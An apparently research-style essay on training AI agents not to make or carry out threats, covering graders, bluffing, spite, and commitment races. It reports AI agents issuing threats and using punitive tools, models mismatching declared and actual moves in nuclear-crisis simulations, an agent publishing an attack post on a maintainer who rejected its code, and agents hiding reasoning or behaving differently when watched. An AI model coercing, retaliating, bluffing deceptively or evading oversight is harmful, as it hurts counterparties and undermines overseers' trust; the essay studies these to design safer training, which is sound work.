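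Graders have the most trouble identifying threats that are never stated. For example, an agent might move its advertising budget into a rival's home city before a negotiation, then ask for a concession without mentioning the move. The messages contain only a polite request, and the action log records the move but not whether the agent meant it as a threat or simply wanted customers there.

Delegation creates another loophole. An agent could build a subagent that values harming the target for its own sake and send it to negotiate. The subagent could then truthfully announce that it will do the harm unless the target pays, and this would count as a warning given the subagent's own interests. A single agent could do something similar by signing a side contract that pays it 5 for carrying out the harm, which would turn the −2 in the asset example into +3. To close the loophole, the rule has to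 use the interests the original agent had before it made these arrangements. The grader then needs records of everything the agent set up, but the agent may have instructed its subagent only to negotiate firmly.

### Banning too much and catching too little

A crude rule against announcing harm forbids legitimate bargaining and lawful deterrence, and it misses unstated threats.

Definitions of a threat written for other purposes can easily be too broad. In the content-moderation scheme used in *Jagged Judges* (2026), the category "Threat" covers any communication of intent to inflict "harm or loss" on another person. Read literally, that includes a notice that the sender is about to file a valid lawsuit, and a statement that the speaker will hurt someone, with no demand attached. A platform may have good reason to remove such statements, but they are not attempts to get something by threatening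 harm.

Philosophers' definitions can also be too broad. Suppose Jones strongly disapproves of Smith's television watching, and Smith proposes to change his habits if Jones pays him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Gorr accepted that his account would count this as coercion. Smith watches television because he enjoys it, so a rule that took into account his interests besides the payment would not classify his proposal as a threat.

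*Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) uses a more careful rubric to label threatening language in negotiations between language models over shared resources. The label requires a stated or implied bad consequence if the partner doesn't comply, coercive or punitive wording, and an attempt to influence what the partner does. It excludes neutral explanations of the game's rules, firm preferences, and refusals without a threatened consequence.

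Even this rubric has trouble with baselines. In the game, both agents get nothing for the round if their combined requests for a resource exceed the supply. In one exchange, an agent told its partner that it would buy 6 units if the partner committed to buying 4, and would otherwise buy 10. The judge model labelled this as threatening because the agent was using the larger purchase to pressure its partner. But the agent might have bought 10 without an agreement anyway, in which case it was only telling its partner what to expect. The rubric covers the tone and aim of the message but not the agent's other reasons to buy, so the judge may label a blunt warning as threatening and miss a threat made in mild language.

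The agents in that game also kept notes that their partners couldn't see. A grader with access to the notes might learn what an agent had planned to buy. The notes would be less reliable evidence in training, because an agent punished for what it wrote in them could learn to leave out its real reasons.

Evidence of the second error comes from experiments by Smith and colleagues, who instructed agents to coerce others and gave them tools for imposing penalties. In the three settings where one agent needed another's approval, agents used a tool to impose a penalty in 65 per cent of the coercion runs. They stated a conditional threat against the other agent in 54 per cent, and a threat to a named person in 40 per cent. The researchers identified tool use from the action log instead of asking a model to find it in the conversation. A rule that covered only announced threats would have missed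 any run in which an agent imposed a penalty without saying anything.

But reading the log isn't enough to tell whether an action is a threat. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never expressed a threat (17 cases in 2,221 runs for Opus and 4 in 2,240 for Sonnet), but in the three approval settings each model used one of the punitive tools in about a quarter of its runs. Almost every time, it recorded the other agent's review as blocking a software release. Smith and colleagues call this a routine step that is at most ambiguously coercive. A grader would mark many harmless runs as violations if it counted every use of the tool as a threat, but would miss agents using the tool as leverage if it ignored those uses.

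### How well people and models agree on what is a threat

Smith and colleagues also provide the most direct evidence on grading. Claude Sonnet 5 read each conversation and judged, among other things, whether one agent had expressed a threat. The researchers then recruited 247 people through Prolific, an online research platform, to answer the same questions about 300 conversations. Two people independently rated 53 of these, for a total of 353 ratings.

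Under their written guidance, annotators were to count a statement as a threat if it said that rejecting a proposal would have bad consequences for the other agent or a third party, or if it gave an ultimatum, such as a warning that the speaker would have the other agent's access revoked. They were not to count urgency about deadlines or descriptions of the problems a delay would cause.

| Question | Annotator and model agree | Kappa | Two annotators agree | Kappa |
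|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the agent express a threat? | 82% | 0.53 | 77% | 0.39 |
| All four questions about the conversation | 75% | 0.45 | 68% | 0.27 |

Kappa measures agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected from chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For threats, the percentages and kappas imply that chance alone would have produced about 62 per cent agreement, so 82 per cent is less impressive than it looks. People still agreed with the model more often about threats than about persuasion, refusals or changes to the proposal, the subjects of the other three questions. The 77 per cent agreement between two annotators could be off by about 11 points either way, because it comes from only 53 conversations.

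People also disagreed with one another at least as often as they disagreed with the model, so a disagreement doesn't necessarily mean the model was wrong. In a second part of the test, annotators reviewed the passages the scorers had labelled as coercion and judged 83 per cent of those labels correct.

Other forms of pressure are also hard to label. In *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025), five college students marked dialogues for mental manipulation, a broader category that includes shaming and feigned innocence. Their agreement is usually considered moderate, with a multi-rater kappa of 0.429. They found it easier to agree on dialogues without manipulation.

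These figures measure how consistently people and models apply a written rubric, not whether graders can separate a threat from a warning. Smith and colleagues' guidance counts it as a threat when an agent says a rejection will lead to a bad performance review, even if reporting the rejection is part of the agent's normal duties. Two graders could agree on that label without considering what the agent would otherwise have done. *How LLMs distinguish threats from offers*, by Julia Karbing, Philip Torr and Lewis Hammond, was still forthcoming when Smith and colleagues cited it.

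If threats are rare, a grader with modest error rates can penalise harmless negotiations more often than threats. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 negotiations contain a threat, and that a grader catches 90 per cent of the threats but also flags 10 per cent of the harmless negotiations. It will flag 9 real threats and 99 harmless negotiations, so about eleven of every twelve penalties will be for acceptable behaviour. An agent trained with this grader could learn to avoid firm bargaining in general.

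A developer can avoid much of this difficulty by training in games with known payoffs. In the asset example, the developer makes the harmful act lower the agent's payoff by 2, so the grader can look up whether the agent had any other reason to do it. The developer can also run the game again with a target that can't receive messages. If the agent still does the harm, that is evidence that its announcement was a warning. Such games are easy to produce in large numbers, but restraint learned in them, or in training against blackmail, may not carry over to other situations.

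### The simplest checkable version

The simplest version is a rule that the agent never explicitly states that it will harm someone if another party doesn't comply. A grader can check this from the transcript by looking for a demand, a harmful act the speaker says it will take, and a condition connecting the two. The agent can follow the rule without predicting how the target will respond.

The developer can keep the rule from forbidding ordinary business by listing what counts as harm, such as injuring people, damaging property or systems, and publishing private information. The list would leave out refusals to deal, valid legal claims, and penalties that both parties have agreed to. Writing the list requires value judgments, but the developer makes them once, so the agent and the grader don't have to make them in every negotiation. The grader would still need outside information to tell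 a valid legal claim from a baseless one.

The rule doesn't cover hints, silent movements of assets, or harm done first and explained later. It misses a subagent's threats unless the grader also reads the subagent's messages. It also forbids some useful warnings, including the one in the second row of the payoff table, where the target would rather lose 10 than suffer the full harm of 20. To allow those warnings, the grader would again have to determine what the agent would otherwise have done, which is usually impossible from the transcript.

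## Not carrying out threats

An agent with this disposition doesn't carry out the harm it threatened when the target refuses. It could still threaten people every day, as long as every threat was a bluff. It could also retaliate against people who turn it down if it had never threatened them, because it wouldn't be carrying out a threat. The harm to those people would be the same as if it had threatened them first.

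Something close to this unannounced retaliation happened in February 2026. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh describes rejecting code that an AI agent had submitted to matplotlib, a Python charting library he helps maintain. Willison (2026), in a blog entry with the same title, reports that the agent responded with a link to a post it had written attacking Shambaugh for the decision. Shambaugh describes no earlier threat. The agent's anonymous operator later said that nobody had told it to attack him. Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20 per cent chance that its operator directed it, and a 5 per cent chance that a human was posing as an AI.

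### Bluffing in the asset example

If the threatener in the asset example always walks away after a refusal, and the target still concedes half the time, the threatener gains an average of 5 (half of 10) and the target loses an average of 5.

| What the threatener does | Threatener | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Executes the threat after every refusal | +4 | −15 |
| Bluffs, and the target believes it half the time | +5 | −5 |
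| Bluffs, and the target knows it will hold back | 0 | 0 |

If targets concede equally often, bluffing is better for both sides than carrying out threats. But how often targets concede depends on what they believe. If half of targets concede to a threatener with a record of carrying out threats, a bluffer does better only while more than 40 per cent concede to it. A threatener disposed not to carry out threats therefore has a reason to hide that disposition. Targets benefit from the restraint whether or not they know about it, but the threats stop benefiting the threatener only once targets know.

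*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) shows how an experiment can record statements and actions separately. Three models, all since superseded, played national leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. Each turn, a model publicly declared what it intended to do and privately chose an action, which didn't have to match. The two matched about 70 per cent of the time on average. Once a crisis reached the nuclear level, Claude Sonnet 4 usually did more than it had declared, so a mismatch was not always a bluff.

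Claude threatened strategic nuclear strikes in 64 per cent of its games but never started an all-out nuclear war. This may reflect restraint, or it may reflect how often Claude was winning. It won eight of its twelve games against the other models, and in those games it may never have had to decide whether to carry out its threats.

A model's history of bluffing isn't good evidence that it will hold back later. On Payne's escalation scale, where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war, GPT-5.2 announced an action rated 350 on one turn but took one rated only 80. On the next turn, the last of the game, it announced and carried out an expanded nuclear campaign, rated 725. Its opponent, Gemini 3 Flash, had noticed the gaps between GPT-5.2's words and actions and predicted that it would stick to conventional forces.

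### Intending to retaliate and retaliating

If bluffs stop working once targets see through them, an agent that wants its threats to succeed may need to mean them. Philosophers writing about nuclear deterrence asked whether someone can sincerely intend to retaliate without being the kind of agent that would do it. Their answers help settle whether a developer should target the act of carrying out a threat after the other side refuses, the earlier intention to carry it out, or the desires behind both.

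Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, imagines a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, because spies would probably discover a bluff. If the attack came anyway, retaliating would kill millions of innocent people, and the nation knows that it would then have conclusive moral reasons to hold back. Kavka argues for three uncomfortable conclusions:

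1. It can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out.
2. A rational and morally good agent can't form this intention, because it knows it would have conclusive reasons not to act on it.
3. Such an agent might therefore be right to corrupt itself, by starting some process that will change its values until it is willing to retaliate.

David Gauthier replied in 1984 that if it is rational to adopt the intention to retaliate, it is also rational to carry it out. Lewis (1984), in *Devil's bargains and the real world*, disagreed, arguing that forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are different acts, so one can be right and the other wrong. But he admitted that nobody acquires an intention just by muttering "I shall". It takes a desire that would motivate the act. In his view, people who intend to retaliate uselessly are vengeful, even if they formed the intention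 for the excellent reason of protecting their country.

Gauthier later withdrew his defence of deterrence. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he compares threats with assurances, such as a farmer's promise to help with a neighbour's harvest if the neighbour helps with his first. Keeping the promise takes some work, but the farmer is still better off than if he had never made it, because without it the neighbour wouldn't have helped. Carrying out a failed threat leaves the threatener worse off than if it had never made the threat, with −2 instead of 0 in the asset example. Gauthier concludes that it is normally irrational to carry out a single failed threat, and that a rational agent who knows this can't sincerely make such a threat.

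Gauthier allows an exception for a general policy of making and executing threats. Suppose the threatener in the asset example makes ten threats and five targets concede. It gains 50 from the concessions and loses 10 by executing the other five threats, so the policy leaves it 40 better off. Executing a failed threat can then be rational by Gauthier's test. The exception doesn't cover what he calls apocalyptic threats, where the threatener would lose more by executing the threat than it could ever gain from the policy.

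If Lewis is right that the two acts are separate, a developer can train an agent to hold back after a refusal without first deciding what it should intend or announce. Training this restraint could still affect what the agent announces. Kavka's and Gauthier's arguments imply that a rational agent that knows it will hold back cannot threaten sincerely, so any threats it makes are bluffs. A language model may not be that consistent, and could announce a retaliation without a settled plan to carry it out.

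The arguments also count against training an agent to mean its threats but not carry them out when they fail. If Lewis is right about intentions, the training would have to give the agent a motive to retaliate, and that motive would still be there after the threatened party refused to comply.

Gauthier's exception affects the choice of training games. An agent trained only in single disputes could learn that carrying out a threat never benefits it, and then carry out threats in deployment because it deals with thousands of targets who can learn from one another. The agent has to show restraint even when carrying out a threat would help it later, so the developer has to include some of those cases in training.

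### What a grader must know

To label an act as carrying out a threat, a grader must know that the agent made a threat, that the target refused, and that the agent wouldn't have done the harm anyway. The transcript usually shows whether the first two happened, although a counteroffer or silence may be hard to classify as a refusal. Judging whether the agent would have done the harm anyway raises the same baseline problem as deciding whether an announcement is a threat. But the grader at least has an act to examine, and a log may record what the agent lost by doing it.

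How a grader judges contract enforcement depends on which interests it counts. The creditor who sues at a loss over a $10 debt may still come out ahead by showing other debtors that it always collects. Gauthier's example is a firm that retaliates whenever a competitor cuts prices, even when that particular retaliation doesn't pay. If the grader counts reputation as an ordinary interest, it will excuse most executed threats, including the one in the asset example, because carrying out a threat may make the next target more likely to concede. If it ignores reputation, it will penalise routine debt collection. A developer could compromise by counting reputation only when the agent enforces terms the other party had agreed to.

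In self-defence cases, the grader has to know whether the danger was over. Suppose one agent is deleting another's files, and the second threatens to cut off the first's network access unless the deletion stops. If the deletion continues, cutting off access protects the remaining files, so the second agent had a reason to do it whether or not it gave a warning. If all the files are gone, cutting off access protects nothing unless the first agent would have attacked again, which the grader would have to predict.

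Judging whether an act is morally justified wouldn't settle whether to label it as carrying out a threat. Farrell, in *Justification of Deterrent Violence*, argues that some deterrent violence is justified on the same grounds as self-defence. He starts from a case where a wrongdoer forces someone to choose between harming the wrongdoer and suffering harm. Retaliation could be justified on these grounds and still carry out a threat, because its only purpose may be to make the threat believable.

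A developer may want an agent to punish rule-breakers even at a loss. Suppose an agent that runs an online marketplace tells a seller to refund a customer or face suspension. The seller refuses and the agent suspends the seller, so the marketplace loses its commission on the seller's future sales. This fits the definition of an executed threat, but few developers would want to train this behavior away. The grader could check whether the marketplace had published the rule in advance and applied it to every seller. But an agent that writes its own rules could turn any demand into a rule.

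An agent can also arrange the harm before the target refuses. Suppose it schedules a program to publish a rival's data at noon unless the agent cancels the job. The rival refuses at eleven, the agent does nothing, and the program publishes the data. A grader that looks for a harmful act after the refusal will find none, so the disposition must require the agent to cancel the job if it can. If it can't, its mistake was making a binding commitment by setting up the program. Kavka lists machines like this among the ways to make a threat believable, along with handing the retaliation to people eager to punish or becoming someone who will carry it out.

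Harm can also exceed what the agent chose. To represent accidents, Payne's simulation occasionally replaced a player's action with a more violent one, and only the affected player was told. When GPT-5.2 chose the expanded nuclear campaign, the simulation replaced it with all-out war. A grader that saw only the outcome would have blamed the model for a much worse choice than the one it made.

### Spite and vengefulness

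An agent might carry out a threat simply because it wants the target to suffer. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) calls an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it wants to frustrate others' preferences as an end in itself. A vengeful agent wants to do this to those it thinks have wronged it or broken a norm. An agent that punishes only to deter future offences isn't vengeful by this definition.

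Very little spite is enough to change what happens in the asset example. Suppose the threatener counts each unit of the target's loss as a gain of *s* to itself. If it carries out the threat, it loses 2 and the target loses 20, so the act is worth 20*s* − 2 to the threatener, which is positive whenever *s* is greater than 0.1.

The definition of a threat can miss an agent that is spiteful towards everyone, as it can miss a subagent built to value harming the target, because the spiteful agent would have done the harm anyway. The definition still covers a vengeful agent, which would have left the target alone if the target hadn't refused. To cover spiteful agents too, a developer can ignore any satisfaction an agent gets from the harm itself when working out its interests.

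Macé and colleagues describe four ways training might select for spite, one of which is that spite can make an agent's threats more effective. Other agents may give in more readily to an agent they expect to fight even at a loss to itself, so training could favour agents that would do so. The strategist Bernard Brodie wrote in 1959 that deterrence requires an enemy to expect a "vindictive and irrational" response to an attack (quoted in Zagare 2023, *Double Deterrence*). Training would favour spite for this reason only where threats work. In Payne's simulations, threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance, so an agent trained there might gain little from seeming vengeful.

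Spite can also earn reward directly in competitive training, as with the two SmartVault reporters, even if no other agent knows about it.

Models may also learn spite from people. If a model trains on the choices of someone who often retaliates without benefiting, a desire for revenge would help it predict those choices. *Outraged AI* (2025) tested language models on a task that psychologists use to study costly punishment. A model saw how one player proposed to divide 30 points with another, and could pay to punish the proposer even though it had no stake in the division. The study concluded that the models put emotion before cost when enforcing fairness.

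But *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found almost no sign of retaliation in a game where players could punish one another. The correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it dealt in the next was between −0.13 and +0.12 for every model size. Most of the models punished generous players more than selfish ones. The option to punish raised human players' final contributions by about twelve tokens but slightly lowered the simulated agents' contributions. The two studies used different tasks, and punishing on behalf of someone else isn't the same as taking revenge. Together, the studies suggest that a model's willingness to punish isn't enough to show that it is vengeful.

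The remaining possibility is that an agent learns to punish for a good reason and then also punishes where that reason no longer applies. Something like this may have happened in humans. Macé and colleagues cite a 2019 review by Jackson and colleagues, which found signs that people don't consciously consider deterrence when they take revenge, and may take revenge in ways that make no sense as deterrence.

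Several of the suggested remedies don't require anyone to recognise spite in a particular act. Developers can replace zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same skills and filter out human data that could teach a model to retaliate. They can also remove games like Chicken, in which each side does better by yielding if it expects the other to stand firm, so an agent gains by seeming committed to a fight.

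A developer who wants to penalise spite itself has to distinguish it from desirable punishment, a problem Macé and colleagues leave unsolved. They want agents to punish uncooperative behaviour sometimes, and a spiteful agent and a sensible one may act identically. They call for a clearer account of what would be strong evidence of spite, and for automated tests and ways to question an AI about its reasons for punishing.

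One possible test for vengefulness uses situations where punishment can't deter anyone, such as the last round of a game with no observers and an opponent the agent will never meet again. If punishing lowers its own score, an agent that punishes only to deter has no reason to do it there, but a vengeful agent may do it anyway. The results could still mislead, because an agent that learned to punish in long games might do so in the last round out of habit, and a vengeful agent might hold back because it suspected that a developer was watching.

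A developer could avoid the problem by training an agent never to punish, but other agents might then exploit it. Macé and colleagues acknowledge that an AI may get worse offers from competitors who see it as less spiteful, but they expect the effect to be fairly small, partly because competitors may know little about the AI's actual preferences.

### Punishments that never occur in training

Training may fail to remove an excessive punishment from an agent's strategy if the agent never inflicts it during training. Macé and colleagues give the toy example of grim trigger, a strategy in which an agent cooperates until its partner defects once, then punishes the partner for the rest of the game. If every agent in training cooperates because it expects this punishment, the punishment never happens, so its harshness never lowers any agent's reward.

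Suppose two agents each earn 3 per round when they cooperate and 1 per round while either is punishing the other, and that the prospect of one round of punishment is enough to keep both cooperating. An agent that would punish for a single round and an agent that follows grim trigger will both earn 3 in every round of training. Their transcripts will look the same, so even a perfect grader couldn't tell them apart.

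Suppose that, after deployment, a message goes missing in round 10 of a 100-round relationship and one agent mistakes this for a defection. Each side loses 2 if that agent punishes for a single round, but 180 if it follows grim trigger and punishes for the remaining 90 rounds.

Training might even favour the harsher agent. Macé and colleagues suggest that a basic desire to punish defectors may be simpler for a model to learn than a habit of judging how much punishment each situation calls for.

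An agent whose threats usually work poses the same problem. A grader can see whether the agent carries out a threat only when the target refuses. If every target concedes, that never happens, and if 99 in 100 concede, a thousand training episodes will contain only about ten refusals.

Developers can create the missing situations by programming some targets to refuse every demand. Macé and colleagues also suggest searching for inputs that provoke conflict and penalising spiteful responses to them. Adding random accidents like those in Payne's simulation would force agents to respond to apparent betrayals. With any of these methods, the grader would still need a standard for how much punishment is too much.

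The agent should also refuse when it has a lot to lose. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time in Payne's games without a deadline, but in every game where it faced defeat by a fixed date. The scenarios also differed in other ways, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. Still, a developer who had tested the model only without a deadline would have greatly overestimated its restraint.

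### The simplest checkable version

The simplest version is a rule that the agent never harms a party that has just refused one of its demands if the agent would lose more by inflicting the harm than it would gain in that dispute. The grader checks for a demand, a refusal and a harmful act soon afterwards, then compares the agent's loss from the act with its gain. In a training game, the developer has set both figures. The grader doesn't need to find a threat or work out the agent's motive. To comply, the agent needs to know what it demanded, what answer it got and what it would lose by the act, but it doesn't have to predict how anyone else will behave.

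Outside such games, it can be hard to tell whether an agent loses more than it gains by carrying out a threat. The post about Shambaugh took the agent little more than computing time, and he believes it was meant to shame him into accepting the code. A grader would first have to decide whether submitting code counts as making a demand, and then whether the agent could expect to gain more from the post than it used up. Banning all harm after a refusal would avoid this comparison, but it would also stop a creditor from spending $30 to recover $100.

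The rule permits bluffs. It doesn't cover spiteful harm to someone who has refused nothing, or harm that the agent delays until long after the refusal. It also doesn't cover harm inflicted by another agent or by a device set up beforehand, unless the grader has records of those arrangements. The rule forbids some punishment that a developer may want, such as suspending a dishonest seller even when the suspension loses money. The developer could make an exception for penalties in signed contracts and published rules, but the grader would then have to check that the agent hadn't written the published rule to support its own demand.

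## Delaying binding commitments

An agent disposed to delay binding commitments puts off irreversible steps while it can still learn something relevant. It may commit itself in the end, and it may make threats and carry them out, as long as it can change its mind along the way. The disposition applies when an agent could set up a device that automatically punishes a refusal, because once the device is in place, the agent can't hold back after the refusal.

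### Why agents race to commit

*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) explains why agents might rush to bind themselves. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, because the other can then only swerve or crash. If both throw out their wheels before either sees the other do it, they crash.

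Kokotajlo describes agents that choose entirely by expected consequences. Such an agent will threaten anyone it expects to give in without retaliating. It will also give in to credible threats, unless it cares enough about its reputation. Whichever agent commits first can therefore largely control what the other does.

Whether an agent commits "first" here depends on what it knows when it commits, not on clock time. An agent can only give in to a commitment it has learned about, so a commitment made on Monday doesn't influence an agent that binds itself on Tuesday without hearing of it. Studying a counterpart can therefore put an agent at a disadvantage, because it may discover a commitment that it is better off giving in to. All the agents would benefit if everyone learned more before committing, but each has a reason to commit while it still knows little.

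Kokotajlo gives an example in which two AIs each resolve to punish bullies heavily, but have different ideas of what bullying is. Suppose they later have to divide 100 units of computing power, of which the first can use all 100 and the second at most 50. One standard of fairness, the Nash bargaining solution, maximises the product of the two sides' gains and gives each side 50. Another, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, gives each side the same fraction of the most it could receive, which is about 67 for the first AI and 33 for the second. If the first AI follows Kalai-Smorodinsky and the second follows Nash, each will see the other's demand as bullying and both will be committed to fight.

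One objection is that very capable AIs would foresee this danger. Kokotajlo replies that the race pushes agents to commit early, when they may not yet be wise enough to see it. He isn't certain that this is a big problem. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that a superintelligent AI could escape the race by making its own commitment before simulating its counterpart. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, and now claims only that the proposal might prevent disaster when two demands overlap slightly.

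### Two demands for 60 per cent

In DiGiovanni's example, which works like the game of Chicken, two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a resource. Suppose the resource is worth 100 and each AI has to decide before it can verify what the other has done. If neither locks in the demand, they split the resource evenly. If only one does, the other finds out in time to avoid a fight and accepts 40. If both do, they fight and destroy the resource. Each cell gives the first AI's payoff, then the second's.

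| First AI | Second AI waits | Second AI locks in 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Waits | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
| Locks in 60 | 60, 40 | 0, 0 |

If an AI thinks the other AI will lock in its demand with probability *p*, locking in is worth 60(1 − *p*) and waiting is worth 50(1 − *p*) + 40*p*. Locking in is better whenever *p* is below 20 per cent. If each AI puts *p* at 10 per cent, each expects 54 from locking in and 49 from waiting, so both lock in and get nothing.

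Both AIs calculated correctly, but each was wrong about the other. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), DiGiovanni thinks a good theory of AI bargaining shouldn't assume that agents have accurate beliefs about one another's commitments or that they reach an equilibrium.

Now suppose each AI can add an escape clause, under which it demands 60 but settles for less once it verifies that the other has locked in 60 as well. If both have the clause, they split the resource evenly. If only one has it, that AI accepts 40 and the other gets 60. Adding the clause therefore raises an AI's payoff from 0 to 40 if the other AI lacks it, but lowers it from 60 to 50 if the other AI has it. These are the same payoffs as before, so an AI will leave the clause out if it thinks the chance that the other lacks it is below one in five.

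If the clause commits the AI to accept whatever is left, a counterpart can exploit it by first committing to a demand for 90. A minimum of 40 would prevent this, but each AI would still have a reason to omit the clause.

A waiting period might help more. If a commitment became binding only after both AIs had time to verify each other's demands, neither would bind itself blindly. They would still have to settle which of them should withdraw, and each would prefer that the other did.

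### What counts as a commitment

Five kinds of commitment appear below, starting with the easiest for a grader to see.

| Step | Why it is hard to reverse | What a grader can see |
|---|---|---|
| Posting collateral | The agent loses the deposit if it backs out | The transfer, and usually the terms for losing the deposit |
| Signing a contract | A court or platform can enforce it | The text and signature, though the cost of breaking the contract may be unclear |
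| Fixing a successor's instructions | The successor can't change them, and the agent may no longer control it | The instructions, if the log includes them, but not whether the successor will follow them |
| Changing its own values | The changed agent may not want to change back | A training run or an edited file, but not reliably what the agent now values |
| Adopting an updateless decision theory | The agent keeps to its earlier plan whatever it learns | Possibly nothing, because the agent may do it just by thinking |

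An updateless agent chooses the plan that looks best given its starting beliefs, then follows it even if later evidence makes another action look better. Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once. Some argue that such an agent doesn't need commitments, but DiGiovanni treats the decision to become updateless as a commitment.

An agent's declarations don't reliably show whether it has bound itself. Kokotajlo once resolved to be updateless from then on, and was later glad that he couldn't really commit to anything. A language model that writes "I will never accept less than half" hasn't bound itself unless it puts the sentence somewhere that will constrain it later, such as in a successor's fixed instructions. A grader that looked for strong language would penalise empty declarations and miss binding steps that the model didn't announce.

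Checking whether an agent kept a commitment is a different task from finding out when it made one. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study promises whose breach others can detect by watching what the parties do. In disarmament, for example, a player promises not to take certain actions. If the player never takes any of those actions, a grader still can't tell whether it had bound itself or just didn't want to take them.

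An agent that binds itself to influence a counterpart has a reason to reveal the commitment. A grader might therefore eventually learn of many hidden commitments, though perhaps too late to undo them. DiGiovanni mentions an exception, in which an agent might commit to cooperating because it expects others that reason similarly to do the same. It could do this without proving anything to anyone.

Partial commitments are also hard to label. In DiGiovanni's model, an agent can rule out some options early and delay choosing its full strategy until it has learned more. It might commit never to accept less than half and leave everything else open, or hand its remaining decisions to a successor trained to follow a particular decision theory. A grader that penalised every partial commitment could deprive the agent of useful ways to prepare for safer bargaining, but a grader that allowed them all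 could let an agent rule out options one at a time until only one was left.

### A rule and the judgment it replaces

A developer could train an agent to follow the simple rule of checking with its principal before taking any irreversible step that binds the agent. The agent needs to recognise such steps, but not to work out whether waiting is worthwhile.

That judgment would require much more. In the example of two demands for 60, an AI deciding for itself has to estimate the chance *p* that the other side will lock in its demand, how long verification will take and how the other side will respond to waiting. It also has to know how bad a fight would be for its principal, which is partly a value judgment. If a fight left each side with 30 instead of nothing, locking in would be the better choice whenever *p* was below one in two, rather than one in five.

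The rule gives this judgment to the principal, who may be no better at it. A company afraid of losing a deal might approve a rigid demand within seconds. A grader can easily check that approval came before the step, but a logged approval doesn't mean anyone thought carefully.

"Irreversible" also needs a narrower meaning than usual. An agent can't unsend an email or easily recover money spent on a train ticket, but few principals would want it to ask each time. The developer could limit the rule to steps that restrict what the agent or its successors may do in later dealings with others, and exempt contracts below a certain value. An agent could get around the rule by signing twenty small contracts instead of one large one, so the grader would have to add up the value of related contracts.

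### When waiting loses

An AI known to wait will do badly in the 60 per cent example. Its counterpart can safely lock in 60, which leaves the AI with 40 instead of the 50 it would get from an even split. One side's waiting is enough to prevent a fight, so the two sides still get 100 between them, whereas they would get nothing if both had locked in. If the counterpart demanded 80, an AI that preferred any settlement to a fight would be left with 20.

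According to DiGiovanni, an AI could protect itself while it waits by blocking information about the other side's commitments until it is ready to make its own. A counterpart that knew this would gain nothing by hurrying to influence it. But the counterpart might do the same, and the two could then unknowingly commit to incompatible demands.

Delay can also be costly in ordinary business. If a supplier holds a low price until noon and the agent's principal doesn't reply until one, the rule would make the agent lose the discount even though signing carried no risk of conflict.

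A binding commitment can also prevent a conflict. If the rising country in Fearon's example could bind itself to restraint but waited until it was strong, its neighbour might attack first. Agents may likewise need to adopt surrogate goals before they make any other bargaining commitments. An agent that delays all commitments would delay these too, so the developer has to decide whether to exempt commitments that reduce the risk of conflict. If it does, the agent or the grader would have to recognise them.

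### When nobody is left to approve

DiGiovanni gives a case where a rule requiring an AI to check in with humans fails completely. Developers worried about misalignment strictly prohibit their AI from changing its values without human approval. A war between AIs then wipes out humanity. Nobody is left to approve a change, so the surviving AI can't adopt a surrogate goal, even if doing so would make later conflicts less destructive.

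The ban is itself a binding commitment, which the developers made before they had thought much about surrogate goals. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for when the change is a surrogate goal and the AI can't check in with humans. He thinks this would add very little risk of misalignment.

But the exception makes the rule harder to apply. Under the original ban, a grader only has to know whether the AI changed its values and whether a human had approved. With the exception, the grader also has to know whether the new goal is a surrogate goal and whether the AI could have contacted a human. An AI that wanted to change its values for some other reason could call the new goal a surrogate goal, or give up too soon on contacting humans.

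Training can't include the real situation, and a capable AI may see through a simulated loss of contact.

### Open-minded updatelessness

A richer proposal lets an agent commit early but reconsider when it thinks of something it had missed. Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, worry that commitment races could push early AIs to become updateless before they have thought of every important possibility. For example, an AI might never have considered that a counterpart could hold some unusual view of fairness, which is different from considering the possibility and judging it unlikely.

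They illustrate the proposal with a version of Chicken in which Alice faces an opponent that predicts her perfectly. The opponent moves first, and Alice sees its move before choosing her own. She gets 0 if she keeps going and the opponent swerves, −1 if she swerves and the opponent keeps going, and −10 if they crash. If the opponent predicts that she will swerve in response to it keeping going, it keeps going and she gets −1. If it predicts that she will keep going regardless, it swerves and she gets 0. An updateless Alice therefore plans never to swerve.

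Some opponents might be "crazy", meaning that they keep going whatever Alice plans. If Alice thinks her opponent is crazy with probability *c*, planning never to swerve is worth −10*c* on average, while planning to swerve whenever the opponent keeps going is worth −1. She should be willing to swerve only if *c* is greater than one in ten.

Now suppose it has never occurred to Alice that an opponent could be crazy. She commits to never swerving, sees the opponent keep going, and only then thinks of the possibility. A closed-minded Alice ignores the new idea and crashes. An open-minded Alice asks what probability she should have given to crazy opponents before the game began. If her answer is one half, never swerving had an expected payoff of −5 from the start, so she swerves and gets −1.

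If the driver decides that the right starting probability was 5 per cent, then never swerving was worth −0.5, which is better than −1, so she keeps going even though she can see that the opponent hasn't swerved.

Open-mindedness can also make Alice easier to exploit. A normal opponent can predict that she will swerve once she thinks of crazy opponents, so it keeps going to make her think of them. She then gets −1, but she would have gotten 0 against the same opponent if she had refused to reconsider. Macé and colleagues consider a second version of the proposal, in which an agent keeps its original plan whenever changing it would leave the agent open to such exploitation. This protects Alice from the normal opponent but makes her crash into the crazy one. They show that no agent can always both avoid exploitation and follow the plan that looks best from the revised starting point. They prefer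 the version that can sometimes be exploited.

An agent that follows this version has to reason as follows:

1. It notices that it has thought of a possibility it had never considered, as opposed to finding new evidence about a familiar one.
2. It decides what probability it should have given that possibility at the start.
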